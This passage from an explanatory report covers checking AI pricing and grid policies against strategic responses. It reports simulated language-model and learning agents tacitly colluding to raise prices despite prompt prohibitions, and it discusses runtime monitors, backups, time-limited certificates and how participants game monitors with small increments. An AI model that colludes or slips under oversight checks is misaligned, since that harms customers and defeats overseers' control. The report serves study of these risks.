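Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether mixing models prevents collusion. Four sellers used inexpensive models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each, for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. These are some of the results for the last 50 periods:

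| Sellers | Average price | Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers' profits were low because their prices were so high that many customers bought nothing, not because competition was fierce. This market would have met a specification that limited only sellers' profits, even though its average price was the highest of all.

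Mixing models made no significant difference to profits on average. Lee argues that it raises profits when Gemini is present, because Gemini starts with the highest price, and lowers them when all four models compete. The evidence for these separate effects is weak, since none remains statistically significant after correcting for testing seven mixtures. The effect on stability is clearer. Markets settled in at most 5 of 20 runs when at least one seller was GPT, and in at least 14 when none was.

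Telling the agents not to collude may not help. In *Institutional AI* (2026), simulated firms run by language models choose how much of each product to sell, and can raise profits by dividing the products between themselves. According to Lee, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an external system that enforced the rule did.

These experiments are also simulations. Fish and colleagues report that companies including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun using such tools, but none of these studies measures the effect on the prices these companies' customers pay.

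### Learning traders and power companies

Traders can collude by trading less instead of charging more. Suppose two traders know that a stock selling for $100 is really worth $110, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If each chooses the most profitable amount given what the other buys, each buys about 333 shares and earns $1,111. If each buys only 250, each earns $1,250. The price then rises to $105 instead of $106.67, so others can infer less from it about what the two traders know.

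In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders who use Q-learning in a more complex market. The traders sustained profits above the competitive level without communicating, and prices became less informative. In an earlier version (2023), they attributed this to two mechanisms, biased learning and the threat of punishment, which correspond to the two explanations in the debate over sellers.

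The columnist Aaron Brown objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves say there was none (Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*). This distinction matters for assigning legal blame, but other traders face the same prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion. The results provide little evidence about how often this happens on real exchanges.

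Power companies that repeatedly bid against the same few rivals might also learn to collude. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four simulated generators on a small network. Each received its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not the others' bids. Across 18 combinations of demand, costs and network limits, prices rose furthest above the competitive level when power lines could reach capacity.

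They then examined three of the most suspicious cases and forced one generator to bid for its own short-term profit. In two cases, rivals lowered their bids and later raised them again, much as Calvano's sellers did. In the third, rivals hardly reacted. They also retrained the generators with very little memory and little concern for the future. The punishment disappeared, but in many cases bids stayed about as high.

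Much of the excess price therefore came from ordinary market power, as with California's pivotal sellers, who could charge more without cooperating. The researchers deliberately chose a network where strong collusion was possible and then picked its most suspicious cases, so two out of three does not estimate how common collusion would be.

### What a test of one algorithm can reveal

Suppose a verifier had tested one of Calvano's sellers against a rival that always charged the competitive price, 1.47. The most profitable response is to charge 1.47 too, so a seller that learned well would have passed the test. In Germany, a trial at only one of two competing stations would have found no change in margins, because margins rose only when both stations adopted the software.

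Other problems are visible in a single program. Every Gemini seller in Lee's experiment opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, whichever models it faced. An inspector could learn from RealPage's software alone whether it used competitors' confidential data. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market. They could make a simulated rival cut its price and see whether the program punishes the cut. But the simulated rival would have to resemble the real one, because much of what the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' own experiments had learned worked only with their original partners.

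Testing the programs together avoids this problem but requires many more tests. Four sellers choosing among four models can form 35 combinations, of which Lee tested 11. With ten models, there are 715 combinations, and each update to a model adds more.

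## Building participants' best responses into the model

Testing pricing programs against one another becomes impractical when there are hundreds of possible combinations. A modeler who knows what each participant wants can instead calculate how participants would respond to a policy and build that calculation into the world model.

### Bilevel programs and Stackelberg games

In a bilevel program, a leader chooses x to get the best value of F(x, y), and a follower then chooses y to get the best value of its own objective, f(x, y):

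choose x to maximize F(x, y),

where y maximizes f(x, y) for that x.

In the notation of the response error, x is the policy π and y is the behavior b(π). The model recomputes b(π) for every candidate policy instead of taking b₀ from old records.

A Stackelberg game has the same structure, with a leader who commits first and followers who best-respond. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) traces the idea to 1934, when the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg changed a standard model of two competing companies. Suppose both companies make a product for $20 a unit, and its price is $140 minus $1 for every unit they make in total. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns $1,600. If one commits first, knowing how the other will react, it makes 60 units and earns $1,800. The other's best response is to make 30 units, which earns it $900.

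The leader gains only because it can't revise its output. Once the follower has settled on 30 units, the leader would earn more by cutting its own output to 45, and a follower who expected that cut would produce more than 30. An AI policy therefore fits the leader's role only if it is a stable, well-understood rule, as Lucas required.

### A rebate for shifting demand

Suppose a grid operator values each megawatt-hour that customers move out of the evening peak at $80, and pays them a rebate of r dollars for it. The first megawatts are easy to move and later ones are harder, so that the cost of one more megawatt is c dollars an hour times the number already shifted. Customers keep shifting until that cost equals the rebate, which happens at r/c megawatts. The operator's net value per hour is

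(80 − r) × r/c.

The operator estimates c at 0.1 using data from a period when the rebate was $30 and customers shifted 300 MW. In a fixed-behavior model fitted to the same data, customers shift 300 MW whatever the rebate.

| Rebate | MW shifted (c = 0.1) | Net value per hour | Fixed-behavior prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | $24,000 |
| $20 | 200 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| $30 | 300 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
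| $40 | 400 | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| $60 | 600 | $12,000 | $6,000 |

The bilevel program recommends a rebate of $40. The fixed-behavior model counts the rebate only as an expense, so it recommends paying nothing and predicts that this will be worth $24,000 an hour. The real value is zero, because nobody shifts without a rebate. Both models predict the same value at the old rebate of $30, so a test there could not distinguish between them.

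The bilevel model can still mispredict the response if its model of the follower uses the wrong c. Suppose the operator measured c in mild weather, and it doubles to 0.2 in a heat wave. The best rebate is still $40, because doubling c halves the net value of every rebate. But only 200 MW shift, so a certificate that at least 350 MW will shift is false. At a $40 rebate, the certificate fails as soon as c exceeds 0.114, about 14 percent above the estimate. With c at 0.2, the operator would have to pay $70 to get 350 MW.

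We also can't determine the shape of the response from a single observation. Customers who shifted 300 MW at $30 might have had nothing left to shift. And c may change after the policy has run for a while, just as the supposedly "deep" parameters in Lucas's remedy may.

### How solvers handle the inner problem

Solving the customers' problem again for every possible rebate is slow when there are many customers and hours. The usual shortcut is to replace their problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at its optimal solution.

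Suppose customers can shift at most 320 MW, and c is 0.1. They choose q to maximize rq − 0.05q², their rebate minus their costs. The method then has four steps:

1. Set the gain from one more megawatt equal to μ, the value to customers of raising the limit by one megawatt: r − 0.1q = μ.
2. Require q to be at most 320 and μ to be at least zero.
3. Require μ × (320 − q) = 0. Either customers are at the limit, or raising it would be worth nothing to them.
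4. Let the solver choose r, q and μ together to maximize (80 − r)q, subject to those conditions.

If customers are below the limit, μ is zero and q is 10r. The net value then rises with the rebate until they reach the 320 MW limit at a rebate of $32. If they are at the limit, anything paid above $32 is wasted. The best rebate is therefore $32, which gives a net value of $15,360 an hour.

*Scholtes relaxation method for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2021) states that this shortcut assumes the follower's problem is convex. For a follower who maximizes profit, this means that each further step adds no more profit than the one before, and that the limits leave no gaps between permitted choices. The limits must also meet some technical conditions. Many real decision problems aren't convex. Suppose a factory can shift up to 100 MW at a total cost of 50q − 0.25q² dollars an hour, so each additional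 megawatt costs less than the last. At a rebate of $20 per megawatt, shifting all 100 MW would lose the factory $500 an hour, so it shifts nothing. Yet the optimality conditions also hold at 100 MW, because shifting slightly less would lose even more. A solver that optimizes the operator's result would pick 100 MW and report a shift in demand that won't happen.

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) describes an alternative that doesn't need convexity. The alternative requires the follower's choice to be at least as good for the follower as any other available choice. This rules out the 100 MW, since the factory can get zero instead of −$500, but it requires computing the follower's best value for every rebate.

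Step 3 is the main difficulty, even in convex problems. Each limit creates two cases, so 20 limits create more than a million combinations. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even if every objective and constraint is linear, so no known method is fast in all cases. Solvers often express each either/or condition using a yes/no variable and a large constant, M. If M is too small, it can exclude the true solution. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) shows how to compute a safe M efficiently, although checking whether a given M is safe is hard.

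Verifying a policy is easier than optimizing one here because the policy is already chosen. For one fixed rebate and a linear model, the verifier can solve two linear programs. The first finds the customers' best achievable result, and the second finds the operator's worst outcome among the choices that achieve it. A policy that sets different rebates in different conditions takes more work because the verifier has to cover all of them.

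### When the follower doesn't care which option it takes

Suppose another factory can shift up to 100 MW at a cost of $30 per MWh. With a $30 rebate, it earns nothing whether it shifts or not. The *optimistic* version of a bilevel program resolves this tie in the operator's favor, so the factory shifts all 100 MW and the operator gains a net $5,000 an hour. The *pessimistic* version resolves it against the operator, so the factory shifts nothing and the operator gains nothing.

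Under the pessimistic version, this example has no best rebate. A rebate of $30.01 secures all 100 MW for a net value of $4,999, and $30.001 is slightly better, but $30 fails. In practice, the operator pays slightly more than $30.

A safety certificate should use the pessimistic version, since a factory with several equally good options has no reason to pick the one the operator prefers. Most research and software handles the optimistic version because it is easier. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the pessimistic problem as effectively having three levels: the leader chooses, the follower optimizes, and the third level selects whichever of the follower's equally good choices is worst for the leader.

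### Several followers

Followers also react to one another. Split the rebate customers into two equal groups that would each shift 200 MW at $40. Now suppose they move their demand into the same night hours, and every megawatt one group shifts raises the other's cost of shifting by 10 cents per MWh. Each group stops where

0.2 × its own shift + 0.1 × the other group's shift = 40.

Solving both equations together gives 133 MW for each group, or 267 MW in total instead of 400. The modeler includes both groups' optimality conditions, and the solution is an equilibrium in which neither group gains by changing its choice alone.

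There may be more than one equilibrium. Suppose two factories can each shift 100 MW, and the rebate pays each of them $4,000 an hour. Shifting costs each factory $3,000 if both do it, because they can share a night bus for their workers, but $5,000 if only one does. Each gains $1,000 if both shift, but a factory that shifts alone loses $1,000, so both shifting and neither shifting are equilibria. The operator may therefore get either 200 MW or nothing from the same $40 rebate.

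In the optimistic version, the factories shift the 200 MW, for a net value of $8,000 an hour. A rebate just above $50 makes shifting worthwhile even for a factory on its own, which removes the bad equilibrium. The operator then nets about $6,000 an hour, $2,000 less than in the optimistic version, but doesn't have to predict whether the factories will coordinate.

### A power company as the leader

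In an electricity market, a power company that wants to know how much power to withhold can treat itself as the leader and the market's auction software as the follower. This follower is unusually well understood. Its objective, to meet demand at the lowest total bid, is in the published rules, so nobody has to estimate it.

Take the earlier company with 400 MW, running costs of $30 and a market price of $60, where withholding 50 MW raised the price to $90. If the price keeps rising at that rate, withholding w megawatts earns the company

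(400 − w) × (30 + 0.6w).

The company's best choice is to withhold 175 MW. This raises the price to $165 and its hourly profit to $30,375, compared with $12,000 if it withholds nothing. A market designer can run the same calculation to see how much a seller could gain under a proposed rule.

This calculation still assumes that rivals keep their bids unchanged. When the software also decides which plants to switch on, its optimization problem is no longer convex, so the optimality conditions cannot safely replace it.

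### Security games and imperfect attackers

Human followers are harder to model. Researchers have tested models of them most directly in Stackelberg security games, where a defender commits to guarding each target with some probability, and an attacker observes those probabilities and picks a target. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) credits systems such as ARMOR, which scheduled security at Los Angeles International Airport, with making this game the standard model. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reports that ARMOR and the similar systems IRIS and GUARDS assumed perfectly rational attackers.

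In an invented example of this risk, one guard protects terminals A and B. An attacker gains 10 points at A or 5 at B if the guard is at the other terminal, and nothing otherwise. The defender loses 20 points if an attack on A succeeds and 5 if one on B does.

| Assumption about the attacker | Time spent guarding A | Average loss if B is the target | Average loss if A is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
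| Perfectly rational | 68% | 3.40 | 6.40 |
| Errors have limited consequences (MATCH) | 75% | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| Could choose either target | 80% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In the first row, the attacker expects 3.4 points from B and 3.2 from A. A perfectly rational attacker always picks B, but a person might not notice the difference, and the defender's loss nearly doubles if the attacker picks A.

One remedy is to model the errors. Under *quantal response*, the chance of choosing a target is proportional to

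e^(λ × expected value),

where a higher λ means a more rational attacker. With λ at 0.76, a value from earlier experiments, the attacker in the first row would choose A 46 percent of the time. The defender's average loss would be 4.8 points, when the rational model promised 3.4.

Another remedy avoids predicting attackers' mistakes. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues proposed an algorithm called MATCH, which caps the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake at a multiple of the attacker's own loss. In the table's second row, that multiple is 1 and both lose 1.25 points. The researchers tested MATCH on 363 people, who chose among eight gates protected by three guards and earned money for their points. MATCH did at least as well as an algorithm based on quantal response in over 90 percent of 104 settings.

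In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) found that modeling attackers can be worthwhile despite that result, which they traced to the particular model used. They replaced the expected value in quantal response with a weighted sum of a target's reward, its penalty and the chance of meeting a guard, and fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people. The new model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 percent of 100 test settings, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response.

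The defender using the new model did significantly better than one using MATCH in 13 of 22 settings and significantly worse in one. Its lead was smaller against improved versions of MATCH. Against the strongest of these, it did better in five settings and worse in three. The researchers had picked settings where the algorithms recommended different patrols, so these counts probably exaggerate how often the choice of algorithm matters.

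Twenty-seven current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit also took part. They played more rationally than the online workers, but in all 22 settings the defender still did better with the new model than by assuming perfect rationality, and the difference was significant in 19. The model's weights came from the online workers, so it transferred reasonably well to people with very different training.

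A model that fits only half of the settings can evidently still improve a defender's decisions, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate, because in the other half an attack on a given target may be much more likely than predicted. Real attackers also learn. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg security games*, developed another model in which an attacker's next choice depends on whether earlier attacks succeeded.

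### The AI Economist

In these games, the follower makes one choice from a short list. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to handle followers whose choices were too complicated for equations. Simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. A simulated government sets income-tax rates for each of ten years and shares the revenue equally. The workers learn to maximize the value of their after-tax income minus the burden of working, while the government learns which tax rates produce the best overall result.

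Training the government and the workers at the same time is unstable, because every change in taxes alters what the workers should do. The researchers first trained the workers without taxes, then under highly random ones. The government started to optimize only after the workers could respond sensibly to many tax rates.

In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the system found nearly the same tax rates as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in that setting. In the more complex economy with four workers, its taxes beat the Saez formula by 8 percent on a measure of total welfare and by 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. The longer preprint, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reports smaller gains of 2 and 8.6 percent with ten workers.

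The preprint also explains part of the advantage. Saez's formula needs the elasticity of income with respect to taxes. A standard regression on the simulated data estimated it at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Much of the mismatch came from trade between workers. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, the prices of both fell, and the poorest workers earned less even though the tax didn't apply to them. The formula misses this effect because it assumes that one worker's reaction doesn't affect the others.

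The workers also learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. For instance, if the first $100 of each year's income is taxed at 50 percent and the rest is tax-free, someone who earns $100 in each of two years pays $100 in total. Someone who earns $200 in one year and nothing in the next pays $50.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the simulated workers adapt to each policy. This is true of those workers, whose preferences the researchers wrote, but it would be true of real taxpayers only if they had the same preferences and options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax policies depends on how one measures welfare and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. The simulated workers can't hide income or move abroad, for example.

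Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* also objects that the simulated workers optimize more thoroughly than any person would. When people played a version of the game, they frequently scored lower than the AI workers, even with a display designed to help them understand it. Assuming a more rational follower isn't always cautious. Simulated workers may reveal a loophole before real taxpayers find it, but they may also respond to an incentive that real people overlook, in which case the model would overstate the incentive's effect.

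The researchers say their conclusions are not meant for real economies. The gains show that the learning method can find good taxes for a given set of followers, but not that the followers resemble people.

### Language models as simulated taxpayers

Language models can simulate followers who are less strictly rational. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 simulated workers different jobs and biographies and had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decide how many hours each would work. The same model acted as the government and proposed tax rates. Each tax year lasted 128 steps, long enough for the workers to finish adjusting before the rates changed again.

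The resulting taxes improved welfare less than Saez's approach did in the paper's detailed results, although its abstract claims the opposite. With the seven American tax brackets, the language model's taxes raised the welfare measure by 93 percent over current federal rates, while a Saez-style search raised it by 114 percent. The Saez-style taxes also did better in a simpler economy with three brackets. The comparison somewhat favors the Saez-style search, because it started from the language model's solution and improved on it.

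Both percentages also depend on how the workers react, and the researchers wrote some of those reactions into the simulation. One sample biography describes an entrepreneur for whom "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success". In the version with less rational workers, the researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves a worker's utility. It is therefore hard to know how much of the simulated entrepreneurs' sensitivity to taxes comes from anything the language model learned about people.

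Karten and colleagues fit the workers' skills to American census data, and the simulated incomes closely match real ones. That supports the model's starting point, b₀, but a verifier needs evidence about b(π). In their main experiments, they didn't compare the workers' reactions to a tax change with those of real taxpayers.

Language models and people have sometimes responded differently to information in the same task, as in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment and the Federal Reserve experiment on herding. A simulated follower has to reproduce how participants respond to information.

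A fairer test would simulate workers' response to a real tax change and compare it with the response economists have already measured. The change should be recent or obscure enough that the results were not in the language model's training data. Otherwise the model may reproduce the published results without being able to predict the response to a new tax.

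## Guarantees that hold across a range of responses

Simulated taxpayers and best-responding factories are both predictions about how people will behave, and a certificate based on them can fail if people behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and easy to inspect, partly because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose that the world model instead include a set of possible actions for each person, without probabilities. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every combination of these actions.

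Let B(π) be this behavior set, the responses that the modeler considers possible under policy π. If the outcome J must not fall below a limit L, the verifier has to prove that

J(π, b) ≥ L for every b in B(π).

The real response, b(π), only has to be somewhere in the set. The same world model can describe equipment precisely and people loosely.

### What the guarantee costs

In the rebate example, customers shift r/c megawatts at a rebate of r dollars, and the operator gains 80 − r dollars an hour on each megawatt. Suppose the operator knows only that c lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Customers shift least when c is highest, so the verifier only has to check c = 0.2. To guarantee the 350 MW it needs, the operator must offer a rebate of 350 × 0.2, or $70. If c turns out to be 0.1, customers shift 700 MW, twice what the operator needs, and the net value is $7,000 an hour, compared with $16,000 at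 a $40 rebate.

Even if c is 0.2, the $70 rebate earns only $3,500, while a $40 rebate would earn $8,000 but shift only 200 MW. The guarantee is therefore worth giving up $4,500 only if falling 150 MW short would do serious damage.

Widening the set costs more and more:

| Highest c in the set | Rebate | Net value per hour if c is really 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.114 | $40 | $16,000 |
| 0.15 | $52.50 | $14,438 |
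| 0.20 | $70 | $7,000 |
| 0.22 | $77 | $2,310 |
| 0.25 | $87.50 | −$6,563 |

An operator who can tell which value of c applies can earn more with the same guarantee. Suppose c is 0.2 in heat waves, which make up a tenth of all hours, and 0.1 the rest of the time. Paying $70 in heat waves and $40 otherwise earns an average of $14,750 an hour, compared with $6,650 for paying $70 all the time. But the guarantee then fails if something other than heat raises c.

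Adding another limit can make a guarantee impossible. Suppose the local lines can carry at most 500 MW of extra demand at night. The rebate would have to be at least $70 if c is 0.2 and at most $50 if c is 0.1, so no single rebate works for both values. The operator could solve this by paying for no more than 500 MW.

### Sets that are too small or too large

If people respond in a way outside the set a guarantee covers, the guarantee no longer applies. In an online discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a post about formally verified systems, commenters considered what it would mean to prove that nobody can pick a lock. One asked whether using a custom-built device would count as picking, and another asked about an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. A proof has to cover every such device, because a burglar could use any one that the designers left out. Similarly, someone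 listing what power traders might do in California in 1998 could easily have left out scheduling power in a circle.

A set that is too large makes the guarantee useless. The same discussion gives an example from interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the method treats the two x's as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1.

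A model of shifted demand can have the same problem. Suppose customers may move anything from 0 to 700 MWh from evening to night, leaving the day's total unchanged. A verifier that sets separate bounds for evening and night must also allow for the impossible case in which customers use 700 MWh more at night and no less in the evening, so it may reject a safe policy. Tracking how quantities depend on one another avoids this, but tracking every dependence can take far too long.

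### The dispute over useful bounds

Critics doubt that a set of possible responses can be both large enough to include the real one and small enough to give useful guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the real world. He thinks advocates of formal verification claim too much, though he doesn't oppose the method and maintained a widely used software-testing tool.

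Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without giving the temperature. She admits that such caution has a drawback, since a test that rejects any virus able to enter human cells would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce bounds that are both sound and informative. Another commenter asked how to do this for human psychology. A third suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than a certain number of bits and limiting the AI system to fewer bits than that, but said nobody knows a good number.

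Ammann had already conceded part of this. She considers the approach unsuited to chatbots, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their differences. She thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains well.

The law of large numbers helps only if people choose more or less independently. If each of 10,000 electric cars independently has a 10 percent chance of charging at 7 p.m., about 1,000 will charge then, and almost never more than 1,150. If all the owners follow the same price signal, all 10,000 cars may charge at once. Guarantees that rely on the law of large numbers therefore suit a grid only as long as the AI policy doesn't give many customers the same reason to act.

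Hatfield-Dodds also wanted a demonstration. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, he bet $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have designed a mechanical lock, formally verified that it can't be picked, and made at least three of them. Although a lock is much simpler than a market, the person who took the bet later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

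Some recent proofs, such as Farina and Perdomo's on stable prediction rules, cover every possible reaction, but they limit prediction error rather than harm. Neither these results nor the SAGEflex project's listed outputs include a proof that a grid controller is safe when participants pursue their own interests.

### Physical limits on behavior

Market behavior is easier to bound than psychological responses because money and equipment limit what people can do. In the neighborhood with 100 electric cars and 7 kW chargers, charging can't draw more than 700 kW, however owners respond to the tariff. A transformer with 700 kW to spare is therefore safe under any charging behavior, although evenly spread charging would need only 175 kW. If software never lets more than 40 chargers run at once, 280 kW is enough.

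These limits cap how much customers can respond, but don't ensure that they respond at all. If the behavior set contains everything physically possible, it includes customers ignoring the rebate, so no rebate can guarantee 350 MW. For that guarantee, the operator needs either an assumption about what customers want or a contract that lets it switch off their equipment. With the contract, the guarantee depends on whether the switches work rather than on customers' motives.

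Financial limits can be too loose to help. In 1987, the insured funds owned about 2.5 percent of the stock market, so they couldn't sell more than that from their own holdings. But if selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 27 percent, as Kyle and Obizhaeva's prediction implies, selling the full 2.5 percent would lower them by about two thirds. That bound allows a crash twice as deep as the one that happened, and it doesn't count other sellers.

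A rule that limits behavior may also shift the harm to something the specification doesn't cover. If the drug depot ships at most 24 boxes a week, its starting stock will always last, but a pharmacy could run out. The specification should limit how many patients leave without their medicine rather than the number of boxes in the depot.

### Auctions in which honesty is the best choice

Some rules give each participant one best choice, whatever the others do. One example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey described in 1961. Suppose a grid operator needs one plant on standby, and three owners could provide one at costs of $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. The lowest bid wins, but the operator pays the second-lowest bid. If everyone bids their cost, the first owner wins and receives $4,000.

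An owner's bid affects whether it wins, but not how much it is paid if it wins. If the first owner bid $4,500, it would miss a sale that would have earned it $1,000. If the second owner bid $2,500, it would win and receive $3,000, but lose $1,000 on the sale. Neither the owners nor the verifier have to guess what others will bid.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends this idea to many sellers and to combinations of products. Each winning seller receives

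the lowest total cost without that seller − the other winners' bids,

where both costs are calculated from the bids. Honesty is the best choice if the software finds the cheapest combination exactly and sellers care only about their profit in this one auction. A seller who meets the same rivals every day may bid with tomorrow's auction in mind.

Honest bids don't guarantee low prices. Suppose the auction counts each megawatt-hour of unmet demand as a $250 cost. Without the pivotal seller, whose 300 MW the market couldn't replace, the total cost would be 700 × $30 + 300 × $250, or $96,000. The other sellers' bids come to $21,000, so the pivotal seller receives the difference, $75,000. Its profit is $66,000, the same as when it bid the $250 cap.

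Collusion can defeat both auctions. In the second-price example, suppose the second owner agrees to bid $5,000 instead of $4,000. The first owner then receives an extra $1,000, which the two can share. The second owner gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because an honest bid would still lose.

In a VCG auction, even two losing sellers can gain by colluding. Suppose the operator needs either plant X, which costs $10,000, or plants Y and Z together, which cost $6,000 each. With honest bids, X wins and receives $12,000. If Y and Z each bid $1,000, they win and each receives $9,000 ($10,000 − $1,000). The operator pays $18,000, and production costs rise by $2,000. Either plant would lose money if it tried this alone, so the proof that honesty is best for each seller acting alone is still correct, but it doesn't cover cases where one company owns both plants or two bidding programs learn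 to cooperate.

### Limiting the policy's share of the market

An owner can also limit the policy's trades instead of relying on how people react. Suppose that the specification still holds if the policy moves prices by up to 5 percent, and that the elasticities add up to at least 0.1. By the price-impact formula, the policy's trades must then stay below 0.5 percent of the market. The modeler needs a lower bound on the elasticities but doesn't have to forecast prices.

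As with the six battery owners, this limit is not enough if others run similar policies. For portfolio insurance, the limit had to apply to all insured funds together. Suppose a 10 percent fall in stock prices must not grow beyond 12.5 percent. Then m, the size of each round of selling relative to the last, can be at most 0.2. With h at 2 and k at 15, insured funds could own at most 0.67 percent of the market, about a quarter of what they owned in 1987. No single fund could enforce such a limit, so an exchange or regulator would have to.

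Share limits also reduce benefits. In the battery example, keeping the spread at $50 or above limits the batteries to 500 MW, where they add $27,500 of value an hour. At 3,000 MW they would add $90,000 an hour. Both figures ignore energy losses and the cost of the batteries.

### Staged rollout with a backup

With a staged rollout, the owner starts small and expands only if the results match the model. Ammann recommends a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy if they disagree. In one design, called *black-box simplex*, the verifier only has to prove that a simpler backup controller could recover from any state the system might reach in the next few steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe.

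Suppose pharmacies can take at most 30 boxes a week from the drug depot, and the backup is an emergency delivery that takes a week to arrive. The AI policy can safely run for another week only if the depot has at least 60 boxes, 30 for that week and 30 for the week of waiting. If the delivery takes two weeks, the depot needs 90. With a slow backup, holding the extra stock can therefore cost more than the AI policy saves.

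A certificate based on a behavior set holds only while people stay within the set, and a monitor can check whether they do. If the operator pays a $70 rebate and customers shift only 300 MW, for example, c must be 0.233, which is outside the set. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but added that it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to treating a certificate as unconditional.

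The certificate can also be time-limited. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This gives the modeler a regular chance to update the behavior set.

Switching to the backup is also a policy change, and people may react to it. Pharmacists who have learned to stockpile may keep doing so after the depot returns to its old rule. Many backups may also start at the same time. If a hundred battery owners use software that stops trading when prices leave the expected range, they could all withdraw during a shortage, when the grid needs them most.

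### Why monitors can be late

Some reactions are hard to see until a policy is large. With k at 15 and the 1987 figures for portfolio insurance, a 10 percent fall in stock prices grows to 12.3 percent if a quarter of the insured funds are using the strategy, and to 16 percent if half are. A straight line through these two figures gives about 23 percent at full adoption, but the formula gives 40 percent. Observers would also learn little from the early stages unless stock prices happened to fall sharply during them.

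After behavior changes, evidence of the resulting errors may take time to accumulate. If reactions raise the model's error rate to one hour in 100, a monitor needs more than 12 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. If the first error causes a blackout, the monitor will have detected the problem too late to prevent it.

Other reactions take months or years. Drivers may become more aggressive only after they get used to autonomous cars, and the rental site's new hosts arrived over two years. A rollout that expands every month could reach full size before either reaction showed up in the data. Turning the policy off at that point wouldn't undo the fact that hosts had bought apartments.

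Monitors also miss effects that nobody measures. In the French job-search experiment, a monitor that tracked only the people offered assistance would have missed the harm to the others. Similarly, a navigation company that only compared its users with other drivers would not notice the average trip getting longer. The owner therefore has to decide before the rollout which outsiders to track, and record how they are doing before the policy can affect them.

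Participants may also learn how to avoid triggering the monitor. If it flags any bid more than 10 percent above the seller's bid in the previous month, a seller can raise its bid by 9 percent a month and nearly triple it in a year without being flagged. If the monitor instead flagged bids more than 10 percent above the seller's costs, it would catch a seller who started at cost on the second increase.
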